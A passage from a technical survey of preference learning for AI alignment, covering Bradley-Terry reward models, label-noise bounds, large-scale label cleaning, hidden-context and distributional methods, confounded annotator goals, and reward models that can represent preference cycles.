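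A second version of the guarantee gives a single figure for all comparisons. If $\xi(\Delta r) \geq \sqrt{\epsilon^2 + 1 - 3\epsilon} + \epsilon$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of them, the model agrees with the true order at least $1 - 4\epsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = \kappa = 0.1$, the model must match 99.5% of the labels and annotators must be right more than 97% of the time on nine-tenths of the comparisons, yet the guaranteed agreement with the true order is only 60%.

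A simpler argument gives a bound that is never lower than the first. The model can be wrong only when the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label, so for the same gaps the model is right with probability at least $\xi(\Delta r) - \epsilon$.

The bigger problem is the premise, which requires a model to match more than 85% of new labels. No model can predict random errors, so if annotators err at random on 25% of comparisons, even the best one can match at most 75% of new labels. The bound therefore applies only to labels that are already nearly clean, and it can't show that a model recovers the true order from noisy ones.

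Sun and colleagues prove a different theorem for noisy labels. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold and the true reward is a smooth function of the text's embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent it), a suitable network's scores converge to the true rewards, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower for embeddings with more dimensions. With a thousand or more, the theorem still guarantees convergence but gives no useful estimate of how much data it takes.

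Their experiments used an existing reward model as the annotator, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and evaluated the newly trained models with best-of-500 sampling. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry model did better than a classifier trained on each response separately to predict whether it won or lost. As errors increased, the Bradley-Terry model's performance fell more than the classifier's. The simulated annotator was a scoring function, so one true ranking existed by design. The experiments therefore show how well the methods handle noise, but not whether conflicts among human labels are noise.

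### Pooling comparisons

A scalar model also needs fewer labels, if its assumption is right. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, show this with a toy example. There are $K$ responses to one prompt, and annotators label each of the $M = K(K-1)/2$ pairs $n$ times. The true chance that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $\tfrac12 + r_i - r_j$, where the rewards sum to zero and lie between −1/4 and 1/4. (This is a linear model and not Bradley-Terry, which keeps the algebra short.)

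An unrestricted pairwise model estimates this chance by $\bar Y_{ij}$, the share of the $n$ labels in which $i$ beat $j$. It learns nothing about the pair from any other comparison. The scalar model first estimates a reward for each response,

$$\hat r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\bar Y_{ij} - \frac12\Big),$$

and then predicts $\tfrac12 + \hat r_i - \hat r_j$. The estimated reward is a rescaled and shifted Borda score. It draws on all $n(K-1)$ labels that involve the response, so many of their random errors cancel.

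Formenti and colleagues bound the largest error over all pairs, because a language model trained against an evaluator may find and exploit its worst mistakes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}} \;\;\text{(unrestricted)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \;\;\text{(scalar)}.$$

The first bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the two bounds are about 0.19 and 0.10 for 10 responses, and about 0.25 and 0.04 for 100 responses. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may differ by a different factor.

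**The example assumes that a true scalar reward exists.** If it doesn't, pooling causes an error that more labels can't remove. If the true preferences are those of Condorcet's three voters, the scalar model ends up predicting an even chance for every pair, which is wrong by 1/6. The bound on the unrestricted model's error falls below 1/6 at 87 labels per pair and keeps falling as labels are added. With few labels, a developer might still prefer the scalar model even if the true preferences are somewhat cyclic.

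The comparison also slightly favors the scalar model. The unrestricted model in the example is a table with a separate entry for every pair, but a practical pairwise preference model is a neural network that shares parameters across pairs, so it also pools some information. The factor of $\sqrt K$ therefore doesn't measure the gap between two trained networks.

### Cleaning 40 million comparisons

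If conflicts are mostly errors, correcting labels should improve a reward model without changing its form. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. They expect cycles among nearly tied answers that differ in style, on subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagree.

The first stage covered about a million comparisons. Language models described the type of task in each one, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. Human annotators then checked a portion of the labels with help from search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model, looked for its errors against the human-checked labels, and retrieved new comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models relabelled the new comparisons,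 with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team ran this loop eight times, so most of the effort went to the areas where a single ranking fitted worst.

The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on the human-checked labels. They kept a comparison if its label agreed with the gold model and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. They then trained eight Bradley-Terry reward models on the remaining 26 million comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that the process leaves contradictory labels "corrected or down-weighted", which in the steps they describe means reversed or discarded.

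The largest of the eight models has 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with the open reward model that had the best previous average, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, and with an experimental version that was also trained on discarded comparisons with their labels reversed.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Previous best (70B) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | With reversed labels (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
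| RewardBench | chat, safety, reasoning | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench v2 | harder, newly written prompts | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | human votes from Chatbot Arena | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | answers one can verify | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | small errors, misleading style | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
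| JudgeBench | difficult knowledge, maths, code | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

These were the best results among open reward models at the time of release. Neither model size nor the amount of data explains them. Even the version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2. In a test on an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 curated ones were enough to pass the previous best.

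Human checking mattered most. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

### Did the filter remove error or disagreement?

For any one prompt, labels that all agree with the same scoring function can't form a cycle. The second-stage filter therefore breaks every cycle in the data, including any that reflects a real majority preference. The cleaned data fit one ranking because of the filtering method, so the fit isn't evidence that the original conflicts were mistakes.

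Some of the results point to mistakes. The team put all the comparisons that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the second stage mostly corrected labels made by machines. Reversing discarded labels also improved the scores consistently, which would be surprising if those labels had been as sound as the ones the team kept. The gain of 13 points on Chatbot Arena votes shows that models trained on the cleaned data are better at predicting ordinary users' choices, on a benchmark that has no answer key.

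However, most of the benchmarks reward agreement with one correct answer, so a model that had lost a legitimate minority view would score only slightly lower. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation guidelines may not capture minority preferences. When an annotator couldn't decide between two responses, the team discarded the comparison. They also caution that they didn't verify the reversed labels and that some discarded comparisons may have been sound.

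Their evidence on consistency is agreement with human judgments, and they don't report the number of cycles before and after. Labels from people and language models combined reached 93% agreement on objective comparisons and 84% on subjective ones, while labels from people alone reached 81% and 76%. Either explanation would predict the lower agreement on subjective comparisons.

The filter can erase real disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their labels gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's. If the filter discards or reverses every vote for B, the resulting labels are unanimous, and fitting them widens the gap as far as the network and its training allow. Best-of-$N$ sampling picks A either way, but in RLHF the wider gap moves much more probability to A.

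Separating error from disagreement would require the same people to judge the same responses more than once, since a careless label should change on a second try, unlike a considered one. Each record in this pipeline contains a conversation, a chosen response and a rejected one, but doesn't identify who chose.

### Coherence in language models' own choices

Evidence also comes from systems whose preferences can be cyclic. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to answer A or B. The team sampled each question repeatedly and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They asked each question in both orders because a model that always answers A would otherwise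 seem to have firm preferences.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that gives each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\big((m_x - m_y)\,/\,\sqrt{v_x + v_y}\,\big).$$

The separate variances make the model more flexible than Bradley-Terry, but it still can't produce a cycle, because $x$ is more likely to be chosen exactly when its mean is higher.

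Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in three ways and found that all three improved with scale, using scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as a proxy for scale. More capable models had firmer preferences that held up better when the wording or order changed. Their fitted utilities also predicted more of their held-out choices. The chance that three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

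This is good evidence that one ranking plus noise can describe a capable model's choices across a wide range of outcomes, but weaker evidence about choices between outcomes of similar value. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list are usually far apart in utility, and even a noisy chooser rarely produces a cycle when the gaps are large. A model could therefore have stable cycles among outcomes of similar value and still show a very low overall rate of cycles.

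The study measured language models' own choices and did not test trained reward models. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating a reward model with a language model's values. The result is more directly relevant to pairwise judges, which are often language models answering the same kind of forced-choice question, although they compare responses to a prompt rather than states of the world.

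It also concerns one model at a time, and Condorcet's voters show that coherent individuals can still produce a cyclic majority. The study did find that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more closely, so a panel of such judges should conflict less often than a panel of weaker ones. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the resemblance comes from overlapping training data, in which case the judges' agreement would be weaker evidence that their shared ranking is right.

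## The case that unstated context hides several consistent orderings

Two annotators can give the same pair of responses opposite labels without either making a mistake. One may have pictured a doctor asking the question and the other a worried parent. In that case, cleaning the labels until they agree discards correct labels, and it is better to find out what context each annotator assumed.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, base this argument on a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen. He called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues think many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a technical question depends on the reader's education, and the better advice on etiquette depends on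 where the reader lives. The training record omits these facts about the reader because it holds only a prompt and two responses.

They connect this to low agreement between annotators, who make the same two-way choice about 65% of the time. But annotators who shared one ranking and each erred independently 23% of the time would agree just as often, so the disagreement could come from random error rather than unstated context.

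### What the fit computes when context is hidden

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. If response $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$ in context $z$, the chance that a label favors $a$ over $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big],$$

where $O$ is 1 if $a$ has the higher utility in context $z$, 0 if $b$ does, and ½ if they tie. The context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, or a fact the annotator knew and the model did not, such as the date. It can also be a random error of judgment, which makes one ranking plus noise a special case of this model.

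The ordering within each context is transitive, but labels pooled across contexts can still contain a majority cycle. This happens, for example, if there are three equally likely contexts whose orderings match those of the three voters in Condorcet's paradox.

A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled labels ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what this means for the contexts:

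$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big].$$

Here $F_z(t)$ is the share of responses with utility below $t$ in context $z$, with ties counted as half. The fit therefore ranks a response by its average percentile across contexts, whereas expected utility averages the utilities. Percentiles don't reflect the size of the gaps between utilities, so coming last by a wide margin in one context lowers a response's average percentile no more than coming last narrowly. This is why the Pell Grant response ranks low in the college-admissions example, even though it helps low-income students a lot and is only slightly worse for the others.

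Ignoring distance can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a rule that responds to intensity could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Even with hidden context, the fitted model ranks responses in the same order as expected utility if each response's deviations from its average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. Random errors of judgment plausibly meet the requirement on deviations, but the deviations for a response that one group needs and another finds useless do not.

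### When 60% of labels favor the worse response

Suppose a prompt has two possible contexts, and annotators always choose the response with the higher value in theirs.

| | Context 1 (probability 0.6) | Context 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |

A wins 60% of the labels, so the fitted model ranks it above B. But A wins narrowly in the first context and loses badly in the second, so B has the higher expected value. A would have the higher expected value only if the first context had a probability above 5/6, but it wins most of the labels whenever that probability is above 1/2.

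Collecting more labels would not reveal the problem. If B were worth 0 in the first context and A were worth 0.8 in the second, annotators would give the same labels, and A would have the higher expected value, at 0.92 compared with 0.40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of expected utilities from such comparisons alone.

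The fit can rank responses in the wrong order even if the majority favors the response with the higher expected utility in every pair. In another of their examples, P is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, Q is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and R is always worth 2. P beats Q and R in 60% of contexts each, but Q beats R in 90%. Q ranks first because its average share of wins is 65% and P's is 60%, although Q's expected utility is only 2.8 and P's is 6.

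Real annotators are less consistent than this, which helps a little. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model within each context of the 60/40 example, A wins 55% of labels in the first context and 27% in the second. A then wins 44% overall, so the fit correctly ranks B first. But if all the values are 10 times larger, A wins 88% in the first context and almost none in the second. A then wins 53% overall, so the fit wrongly ranks A first again. Annotators' inconsistency gives information about the size of small gaps in value, but it gives the least information about large gaps, which matter most.

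Response times could supply some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as the accumulation of evidence up to a threshold. In this model, people tend to decide faster when the gap in value between the options is large, and the paper uses this to estimate average utility. Any such average needs a common scale. The 60/40 example assumes that a value of 1 means the same in both contexts, which is a strong assumption if the contexts are different people.

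### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network outputs a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then uses them to calculate the probability of preferring one response to another with the Thurstonian formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. A second version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread is meant to capture disagreement between contexts rather than a shortage of data, so it can persist as more labels are collected.

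To summarise a whole dataset, the team uses the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu]}{\text{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

A low $r^2$ means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. On HH-RLHF, the first version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for both together. The values for the second version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, but a developer can't rely on a fixed threshold to detect mixing, since 0.53 is the first version's value for the combined data and the second version's value for harmlessness alone.

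In the original dataset, most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests and most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behavior, so a model trained on both could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find deliberately hidden context, but it doesn't show how much hidden context ordinary datasets contain.

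The spread is also useful for ranking. The team took 187 pairs of a safe response and a jailbroken one (a harmful response to a prompt designed to get around safety training). An ordinary reward model trained on both criteria scored the jailbroken response higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32% of pairs when it ranked responses by their mean, but in only 13% when it used the bottom 1% of their distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two points below the ordinary model's. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution penalises any response that scores very badly on one of the criteria.

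However, the method doesn't recover the contexts. In the 60/40 example, A's correct score is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and B's is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. The model draws the two scores independently, so even with these correct distributions it would predict that A wins 48% of the time. The true figure is 60%, and training the model to match it would pull the model away from the correct distributions. The impossibility result also applies to the learned means. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell says the method is mainly useful for detection, since a high variance is a reason to look at the data and represent more of the context.

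### Inferring the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues make the context an explicit input. They treat a prompt $x$ as a partial description of what the user wants, with $p(z \mid x)$ the probability of context $z$ given that prompt. Let $\Delta_z$ be the value of A minus the value of B in context $z$. The gap for the bare prompt is then the average $\Delta = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\Delta_z$. For a model with estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\Delta_z$, they add and subtract $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\hat\Delta_z$ and apply the triangle inequality to get

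$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\leq\; \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z\mid x) - \hat p(z\mid x)|.$$

The first sum is the error in judging responses within each context, and the second is the error in inferring the context.

In the 60/40 example, the gaps are 0.2 and −1, and their weighted average is −0.28, which favors B. Suppose a model scores the responses correctly within each context but gives the first context a probability of 0.9. It estimates the average gap at +0.08 and picks A, and its error of 0.36 comes entirely from inferring the context wrongly. A second model has the right probabilities but puts B's advantage in the second context at 0.2 instead of 1. It estimates +0.04 and also picks A, but its error of 0.32 comes entirely from misjudging the responses in that context. More information about who is asking would help correct the first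 error, while the second calls for better labels for the second context. An ordinary reward model outputs only one number for each response, so a developer could not tell which error had occurred.

The bound doesn't make either task easy. Pitis and colleagues point out that if the context is the sentence "The preferred response is A", judging is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as producing the best response. With no context, all of the error comes from judging. They conjecture that the useful contexts lie between these extremes, where one context settles many comparisons.

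The bound also assumes that the goal is expected utility, but a developer who has separated the contexts can instead combine them by Borda score or by the verdict of a chosen jury of annotators. Other methods keep the contexts separate. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden context for each user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off.

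### A test from the sure-thing principle

The right ranking for a bare prompt depends on the probabilities of the possible contexts and on a common scale only when the ranking differs between contexts. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property whichever of two parties won the next election. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. For a reward model, it means that if A ranks above B in every possible context, A should also rank above B when the prompt leaves the context out.

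$\Delta$ is a weighted average of the contextual gaps, so if they are all positive, $\Delta$ is positive whatever the weights. For the same reason, the gap for the bare prompt must lie between the smallest and largest contextual gaps, which is a stricter test.

The basic test needs contexts that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, such as "the user is a doctor" and "the user is not a doctor". The model scores both responses with each context and then with none. The developer flags every pair that the model ranks one way in all the contexts and the opposite way without any. This requires no human labels. A failure shows that the rankings are incoherent, but not which of them is wrong. The test doesn't apply to pairs like the one in the 60/40 example, where the contexts disagree.

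Savage's principle holds only if the choice doesn't change the chances of the events. It would not hold for the businessman if his purchase could swing the election. Reward models normally meet this condition, because ranking two responses doesn't change who asked the question.

An ideal Bradley-Terry fit passes the test if every pair appears equally often in every context. A response that beats another in every context has a higher percentile in each, and so a higher Borda score. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgments about humanitarian aid, warns that the Borda count can rank a dominated option highest. If "dominated" means worse in every context, this can't happen with complete data.

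When different contexts supply different comparisons, combining their labels can reverse a preference that the contexts share, even if every label is correct. Suppose one context ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst and another ranks them C, A, B, so both put A above B. If annotators compare only B with C in the first context and only C with A in the second, the labels show B beating C and C beating A. The arrow test finds no cycle in these labels and returns the order B, C, A, and a fit to them also ranks B above A.

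### Disagreement that no context removes

People can largely agree on which response is better when the context is stated, which weakens the objection that they will disagree however much context they have. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the stated context determines the better response, and had people check 100 comparisons from each of its two versions. Their choices matched the intended answer 97% of the time in one version and 95% in the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these comparisons to be easy to judge in context, so agreement on ordinary prompts is probably lower.

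Some of the remaining disagreement may concern judgments that are basic in Sen's sense. Adding the judge's name to the context would make the labels consistent, but the developer would still have to decide whose judgment counts.

The view can still hold despite this objection, because it doesn't require full agreement. The model of Pitis and colleagues allows Bradley-Terry noise within each context, so the question is how much of the disagreement is explained by context, which can be measured.

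### Contexts that explain too much

A more serious worry is that hidden context can be used to explain any inconsistency. Given a cycle of three comparisons, one can invent a separate context for each and call all three correct. The definition of hidden context even includes random errors, so no label could be evidence against this explanation.

One way to prevent this is to require that a context also help predict new comparisons. Pitis and colleagues inferred a simulated user's profile from 32 choices, and on new prompts the inferred profile gave most of the benefit of the true one. A context invented to explain away one label would not help predict others.

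Hidden orderings can also explain only some cycles, even if nobody knows what the contexts are. A consistent ordering can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the same mix of contexts judges each pair, the three winning shares can add up to at most 2. Condorcet's voters reach this limit, with three shares of two-thirds. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A with 80% of the judgments each, the shares would add up to 2.4, which no fixed mix of consistent orderings could produce. But the mix probably varies between pairs when users write their own prompts, and then the limit does not apply.

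### Users' goals also shape their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's goal often influences both the prompt and the label. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to prefer them. Lay users rarely ask such questions, so the data contain little evidence of how they would judge those answers. In causal terms, the goal is a confounder, a common cause of what annotators see and what they choose. Besides a record of each user's goal, a reward model needs data with overlap, meaning that users with each goal have judged answers to each kind of prompt.

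They tested this on the version of HH-RLHF with added GPT-3.5 labels. Each model received the annotator's goal (helpfulness or harmlessness) as an input, so the context was no longer hidden. They varied how often the goal matched the type of prompt in 30,000 training comparisons. They then measured accuracy on new comparisons, both where the goal matched the prompt and where it did not, such as a harmlessness judgment on an ordinary request.

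The simplest model took the goal as an extra input. A second model used one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each goal. A third, adversarial model added a penalty if another network could predict the goal from that representation.

| Goal matched prompt type in training | Simple, mismatched test | Separate outputs, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | All three, matched test |
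|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64–68% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64–68% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 64–68% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 61–66% |

With no overlap, all three models did only slightly better than chance on mismatched comparisons, even though they were given the goal. Changing the architecture helped only once the training data contained mismatched examples. When 10% of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model gained more than five points.

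The drop at 100% may overstate the effect of confounding. The mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5 and the matched ones from people, so the models trained without overlap were also tested against a new labeller. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion. The experiment also gave the models the true goals, which a deployed system would have to infer.

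These results complicate the division between inferring the context and judging by it. When each kind of prompt usually comes with the same goal, a model can easily infer the context, but it lacks the examples it needs to learn to judge that kind of prompt by a different goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should assign prompts to annotators at random and ask annotators to explain their choices.

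## The case for models that can represent cycles

A majority's preferences may not fit a ranking even when the full context is stated. Condorcet's three voters could judge the same responses under the same instructions, without error, and their majorities would still form a cycle. Whichever response a reward model scores highest, two of the three voters would prefer another one. Some researchers conclude that developers should use models that can represent such cycles, and should train language models toward a goal that doesn't require a single best response.

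### When a scalar reward exists

Liu and colleagues say that a reward $r$ captures a population's preferences if $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever more than half of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$.

Scores can't form a cycle, so when majority preferences do, any reward function misrepresents at least one of them. For Condorcet's voters, the ranking A, B, C matches the majority on A over B and B over C, but it places A above C although two-thirds of the voters prefer C.

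If there is no cycle and no pair is tied, a suitable reward always exists, namely the number of other responses that each response beats. If A beats B, then A also beats every response C that B beats, because otherwise C would beat A and the three would form a cycle. A's count therefore includes all of B's wins plus its win over B, so A scores higher.

Bradley-Terry training may not find this reward. In Condorcet's example of 81 voters, the majorities had no cycle, but the training ranked B above A even though most voters preferred A. A different fitting method could correct that.

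### How likely a cycle becomes

With three responses, there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. For larger numbers they prove a bound. If at least three annotators each rank all $n$ responses, independently and with every ranking equally likely, then

$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

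where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The theorem leaves their values unspecified, but a cruder argument gives numbers. Three annotators' random rankings of three responses form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, whose orders are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or 44%. With 120 responses it is at least 90%. These figures are far too low, since they ignore overlapping triples. Thirty responses contain 4,060 triples in all, and about 226 of them should be cycles.

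Liu and colleagues extend the result to rankings that favor some responses. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If the weights stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, the bound has the same form, with constants that also depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

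**These cycles appear in small panels but not in the population they are drawn from.** In the Luce model, an annotator ranks $i$ above $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log \lambda_i$. If the weights differ, the majority of the population prefers the higher-weighted option in each pair, so its preferences can't form a cycle. If the weights are equal, the population splits evenly on every pair, and equal scores describe it exactly. The theorem's assumptions therefore guarantee that a scalar reward can represent the population.

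If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 0.1% of the time. With equal weights, cycles still occur as the panel grows (for three responses the rate approaches about 8.8%), but the majorities behind them get closer to an even split.

The estimate applies to a developer who has three people rank dozens of similar responses, but the remedy there is to add annotators, as supporters of the one-ranking view recommend. It is little evidence about whether cycles persist in a large population, because that depends on differences between groups, which the model leaves out. Suppose three equal groups follow the Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1, but the first group's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A and the third's is C, A, B. Across the population, A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about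 51% of choices. Adding annotators would confirm this cycle, even though the majorities are small.

Other departures from the model make cycles less likely. If responses differ only in length and every annotator prefers those closer to their own ideal length, the majorities of an odd-numbered panel can't cycle. Liu and colleagues relax their assumption a little by letting just under half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings, but the rest must still share one set of weights. They show that a response that beats all others still becomes rare, and without such a response there must be a cycle. They cite only one study, from 2001, as evidence that real preferences cycle, so the 6% figure and the bound shouldn't be read as forecasts for human annotators.

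### A score computed from two vectors

A model that can represent cycles needs a score that depends on both responses at once. The direct way is to feed both to a network together, but comparing every pair among 100 responses then takes 4,950 runs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build on a cheaper design called the general preference model. The network runs once per response and outputs a vector $v$, and the score for a pair is

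$$s(y,y') = v(y)^\top W\, v(y'), \qquad W^\top = -W,$$

with $\sigma(s)$ as the chance that $y$ is preferred. The condition on $W$ makes the score antisymmetric, so $s(y,y') = -s(y',y)$. Swapping the two responses therefore can't change the verdict, a guarantee that a language model used as a judge lacks.

In two dimensions, the simplest such score is $v_1v'_2 - v_2v'_1$. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second, so a response beats those that lie less than 180° ahead of it. Place three responses evenly around a circle:

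$$v(A) = (1,\ 0), \quad v(B) = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad v(C) = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

Then

$$s(A,B) = (1)(0.866) - (0)(-0.5) = 0.866,$$
$$s(B,C) = (-0.5)(-0.866) - (0.866)(-0.5) = 0.866,$$
$$s(C,A) = (-0.5)(0) - (-0.866)(1) = 0.866.$$

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. Shortening all three vectors to a length of 0.895 lowers each rate to two-thirds, the same majority as among Condorcet's voters.

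Two dimensions can't represent a cycle of three responses with a clear winner above it. To beat all three, a fourth response would need them all to be less than 180° ahead of it, but no half-circle contains three vectors spaced 120° apart. Four dimensions are enough to represent both, with the cycle in one plane and the winner's advantage in another.

### Adding a cyclic term to a reward

Huang and colleagues' hybrid model gives each response both a reward and a vector:

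$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^\top W\, v(y').$$

Suppose A, B and C keep the vectors above and each have a reward of 0, and D has a reward of 2. With vectors of length 1, the cyclic term in this example lies between −1 and 1. D therefore beats each of the others at least 73% of the time, whatever direction its vector points, and the cycle among A, B and C is unaffected.

The design relies on a theorem that any antisymmetric score splits in exactly one way into a difference between rewards and a remainder that averages to zero for each response across all the others. The reward in this split is a response's average score against the others. HodgeRank scores alternatives the same way when every pair has been compared equally often. HodgeRank computes the split from existing comparisons, while the hybrid model is trained to predict it for responses that nobody has compared.

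Huang and colleagues also argue that the general preference model, in any fixed number of dimensions, can't guarantee that it can represent a winner that beats every response in a cycle. Their proof considers a cycle whose vectors repeat the same pattern in every plane, which leaves no position for a winner. But with four or more dimensions, the model could represent the same cycle in a single plane and use another for the winner. The model can therefore express these preferences, though the proof shows that training could produce vectors that leave no position for the winner. A scalar reward is also a general preference model with the vector $(r, 1)$, since $r \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot r' = r - r'$. The hybrid's advantage must therefore be that it learns such preferences more easily.

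A synthetic experiment supports this. It used sets of four responses in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat all three. The hybrid learned to recognise the winner sooner than a four-dimensional general preference model and reached higher final accuracy. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle.

The main test used RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. In its Ties category, several answers are equally valid, and a model should prefer them to the wrong ones without strongly preferring one valid answer over another. Huang and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, starting from two language models.

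| Model | Gemma-2B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Gemma-2B, Ties | Llama-3.1-8B, Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 | 37.25 | 73.53 |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 | 38.24 | 71.57 |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 | 37.25 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus reward | 57.63 | 70.95 | 39.22 | 74.51 |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus reward | 57.12 | 70.67 | 39.22 | 74.51 |

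The hybrid has the best average in both cases, but only by 1.23 and 0.85 points, and the table has no error bars. The Ties scores are all multiples of 1/102, which suggests 102 prompts. If so, the hybrid beats Bradley-Terry there by two prompts on the smaller model and one on the larger. On the larger model, the two-dimensional hybrid scored more than four points lower than Bradley-Terry in mathematics. Removing the limit on vector length from the four-dimensional hybrid raised its average on the larger model to 71.25, above every average in the table, so design details matter about as much as the cyclic term.

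The benchmark is also a poor test of the case for cycles. It marks answers as right or wrong, so a model gets no credit for representing a cycle among them. The learned split between ranking and cycles is imperfect too. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this term may carry some of the ranking, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

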